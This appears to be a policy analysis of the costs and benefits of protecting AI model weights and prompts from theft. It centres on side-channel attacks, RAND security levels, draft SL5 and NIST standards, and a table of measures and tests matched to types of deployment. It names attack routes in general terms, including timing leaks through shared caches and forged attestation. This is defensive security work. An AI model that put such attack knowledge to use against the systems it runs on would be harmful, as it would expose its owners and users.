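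*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for gaps in another. A less secure copy of the weights is one such gap, so shielding one data centre does little for a model that also runs in an unshielded one. An owner therefore has to decide whether protection is worth the cost for each model and all its copies, rather than for each building.

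### A break-even calculation

All values in the table below are illustrative assumptions. The risks are the independent 1% and 10% from the example above, and the owner spends $100 million a year on computing. If a defence cuts throughput by 5%, the owner must buy 1/0.95 times as much computing for the same output, which costs an extra $5.3 million a year. A defence that makes the computation take three times as long costs an extra $200 million a year.

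| Measure | Yearly cost | Assumed effect | Fall in probability | Smallest loss that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded racks and power filters | $2 million | Removes the side-channel risk | 0.9 points | $222 million |
| Confidential computing | $5.3 million | Halves the insider risk | 4.95 points | $106 million |
| Masking all the model's arithmetic | $200 million | Removes the side-channel risk | 0.9 points | $22 billion |

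Confidential computing costs more than shielding here, but it is worth buying even when the potential loss is smaller, because it stops administrators from reading the weights directly. An owner should therefore count every route to the weights that a measure closes. Masking only the operations that use the decryption key would cost far less than masking the whole model, because those operations are a tiny share of the computing.

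RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Training cost is only a rough guide to the loss from a theft. The owner still has the model, so may lose less than it cost to train. But the thief can use it without restrictions or monitoring, and the resulting harm to other people could be much greater.

The probabilities are even less certain. If the yearly side-channel risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, the shielding is worth its cost only if the potential loss exceeds $22 billion. If the risk is 5%, that threshold falls to $44 million. Nobody has measured this risk for a guarded data centre, so two careful owners could reach opposite decisions about shielding the same model.

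Even an owner who knew the probability might spend too little. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that private companies don't bear the full cost of a breach, which can include harm to competitors and national security. Suppose a theft would cost the company $150 million and everyone else $850 million. The company would lose money by buying the shielding in the table, although society would gain overall.

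### How RAND grades the measures

RAND's scale avoids estimating the loss and asks only which attackers a measure is needed against. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI companies. The experts helped to score how feasible each attack is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND generally placed a measure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents. The levels with measures most relevant to side channels are:

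| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Routine searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; protection from the simplest TEMPEST attacks; no devices near the stored weights; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Noise injection and time delays; formal verification of key hardware; constant inference time; a completely isolated network |

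Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it. Formal hardware verification is a mathematical proof that a circuit meets its specification, so it helps against side channels only if the specification covers them. Constant inference time means that every request takes the same amount of time.

The scale concerns theft of the weights, so it can mislead someone who wants to protect prompts. Constant inference time appears only at SL5, but an ordinary customer can exploit timing differences in a shared prefix cache. A medical service that runs an open model has no secret weights but still needs protection against that attack.

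RAND also doesn't say which level a given model needs. Its experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. At the upper levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, Δp for the additional SL4 and SL5 measures is close to zero. If the second group is right, Δp is also close to zero against the most capable states, though the additional measures could still help against weaker attackers.

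The experts disagreed most widely about two types of attack, one of which was side-channel attacks. They also agreed more about which measures to include at each level than about which ones contribute most, but an owner needs to know which contribute most to apply the decision rule. The measures that would most disrupt work were especially controversial. The experts had a heated debate about limits on output rate, which some called extremely useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

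Confidential computing was an exception. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't yet ready for production. Newer GPUs have since made it much more practical. But the experts gave their views before the memory-bus attacks of 2025, which showed that someone with physical access can forge the attestation that confidential computing depends on. An owner relying on it at SL4 should therefore also control who can open the servers.

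### What the newer standards ask for

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is designed for an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for laboratories whose models are close to automating AI research. The task force wants these laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

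This first version of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare. It includes shielded racks and tamper-resistant chips but doesn't require masking or constant-time code. Constant-time code can come later because it is software. But masked multipliers have to be designed into the chip, so requiring them in a later version could be too late for the chips that laboratories will use in 2028.

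The draft calls for buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. They must check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip could pass all three checks and still leak model weights through power or radio signals. An owner who wants evidence about those signals would have to add leakage tests to the purchase contract.

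NIST's contribution so far is a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239), by Guo and Tomlinson (2026). They invited comments until 25 September 2026, and the July draft appears to be the latest version. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* lists side channels among the dangers of virtual machines and of hardware shared between customers. It also mentions them as a way to steal passwords or other credentials from baseboard management controllers, the small processors that let administrators control a server remotely.

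Those controllers also record each server's temperature, fan speed and power draw. An intruder who took over one might get a coarse power trace without entering the building. Restricting access to these readings is inexpensive and doesn't slow the model.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing and building security into the design, but they give no limits or test procedures for side channels. They leave the site and building to a separate project, so the draft doesn't address shielding either.

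The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company uses to train its own models. It found that operators must currently treat such a site like any other data centre or invent their own controls. It recommends an overlay, a set of AI-specific additions to an established standard such as NIST's SP 800-53. The SL5 draft takes this form. The agenda for a workshop on AI data-centre security (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A less demanding standard may therefore become available for owners who don't need SL5.

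IAPS wants governments to pay for research as well. It says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, but that secret chip designs make this hard for outsiders to check. It proposes that DARPA, the US military's research agency, hire a programme manager for AI hardware security. Better measurements would help every buyer estimate Δp more accurately. No single buyer would receive most of that benefit, which is a good reason for public funding.

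### Cheaper ways to steal a model

Sceptics can point out that a thief has much easier options. No publicly known theft of a frontier model seems to have used a side channel. RAND counts one, arguably two, known leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral, and neither is known to have involved a side channel. Published laboratory attacks are also still far from recovering a complete large model.

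People are an easier target than chips. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated going through people as a highly feasible way to obtain a company's research methods, even for the least capable attackers. Employees can accidentally give away secrets in conversation or at a conference, and metal shielding around the servers doesn't prevent that.

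Side-channel protection takes time as well as money. Isolated networks and bans on personal devices slow everyday work, and security staff who spend a year on shielded racks can't spend it fixing software or checking who has access to the weights. A small company that hasn't yet done that basic work would probably increase its risk by starting with protection against emissions.

### Why an owner might pay anyway

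The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Someone who records radio emissions from outside a building sends nothing to the target and leaves no trace in its logs. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. States also reuse their tools, so even an attack that was expensive to develop can cost little to repeat against another company.

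Waiting for evidence is risky because some protection takes years to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues note that a chip's security features must be in its design before the chip goes into production. IAPS says that building protection into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

Suppose shielding costs $10 million during construction and $40 million afterwards. If the owner can wait safely, building it in has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of needing it later is above

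10 / 40 = 25%

If the system would be exposed while the owner added shielding later, a lower chance of needing it would justify building it in from the start. But an early buyer may install the wrong shielding, because Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how much attenuation the racks need. One compromise is to leave enough space, cooling capacity and cable routes for shielded racks and buy the racks only when a model needs them.

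Some secrets are also small enough to leak quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a year of improvements was equivalent to almost three times as much computing. A 3,000-character description of a new method is 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, which a leak of 5 kilobits per second could carry in about five seconds.

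This argument is stronger for decryption keys than for research methods. A well-designed key stays inside a few chips, so protecting those chips can protect the key. A research method is also in documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing such knowledge among separate teams. Their scale includes shielding against emissions only at its upper levels, and they suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its methods only to level 2.

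Governments already protect their own systems selectively. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a US defence checklist, bases the need for countermeasures on a site's location and the classification of its information. Inspectors must consider countermeasures at every site outside the continental United States but only at selected sites within it. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, applies its emissions guidance to government agencies abroad, secure facilities at home, and mobile equipment that handles classified information.

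An AI laboratory that controls a wide area around its data centre has less need for shielding than one that rents part of a building in a city. IAPS expects many new AI data centres to be outside the West and considers those centres especially vulnerable.

Selective protection works less well for chips than for buildings. An owner can shield eight racks and leave the rest alone, but a chip designer has to add masking to every chip of that type. This raises the price for customers who don't need it, unless a few customers pay for a separate design. Shielding, guards and restricted access are therefore easier to reserve for a few systems, even though masking would stop some attacks at their source.

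On present evidence, the most expensive measures make sense only for models that a capable state would seriously try to steal, and only if the owner is also blocking easier ways to steal them. An owner planning a new building or ordering custom chips has to decide earlier than one who rents ordinary servers.

### Matching measures and tests to a deployment

The decision rule also applies to tests. A test is worth buying if the chance that it changes the owner's plans, multiplied by the saving from that change, exceeds its price. A test whose result nobody would act on is therefore not worth buying, however accurate it is. Suppose a laboratory charges $300,000 to test a GPU for power leakage, and there is a 20% chance that it finds a leak whose repair would save $4 million after costs. The test is worth an average of $800,000, which is more than its price.

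Some measures and tests are cheap enough that even a small reduction in risk justifies them for every service. Owners of open models should spend the rest of their budget on protecting prompts and answers, because shielding can't make public weights secret. When a model runs on customers' devices, the attacker has the chip, unlimited time and a choice of inputs, so the owner should keep the most valuable weights off the device where possible.

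The table starts with these inexpensive measures and tests, and the other rows add to them. A deployment that fits several rows needs the measures from each. For example, a bank that runs a secret model on confidential documents needs to protect both the weights and the prompts.

| Deployment | Measures | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every service, including those with open models | Caches separated at least by organisation; padded and grouped packets; no processing times in responses; restricted counters and power readings | Cache audit with accounts in different organisations; classifier trained on packet sizes and timing; automatic timing tests |
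| Confidential prompts on rented machines | No other tenants; separate cache for each user; confidential computing on listed machines; oblivious tokeniser; packets of one size at a fixed rate | Trace comparison for the host's code; classifier that gets one recording per prompt; independent review |
| Secret weights on devices that customers own | Masking or shuffling where the chip allows it; tamper-resistant key storage | Leakage tests with fixed and random weights; attempts to extract weights from a device of the same type |
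| Secret weights served to the public from a guarded data centre | Confidential computing; key storage protected against side channels; few copies of the weights; no unauthorised devices near the servers | Certification of the key storage that includes side-channel tests; leakage tests on a sample of GPUs; attempted theft by insiders |
| Models that the most capable states would try to steal | Shielded racks; filtered power; isolated network; hardware limit on outgoing data; noise injection; custom chips if the loss is large enough | TEMPEST tests of the equipment; attenuation tests of the finished enclosure; attempts to recover weights and keys; attempts to send data out |
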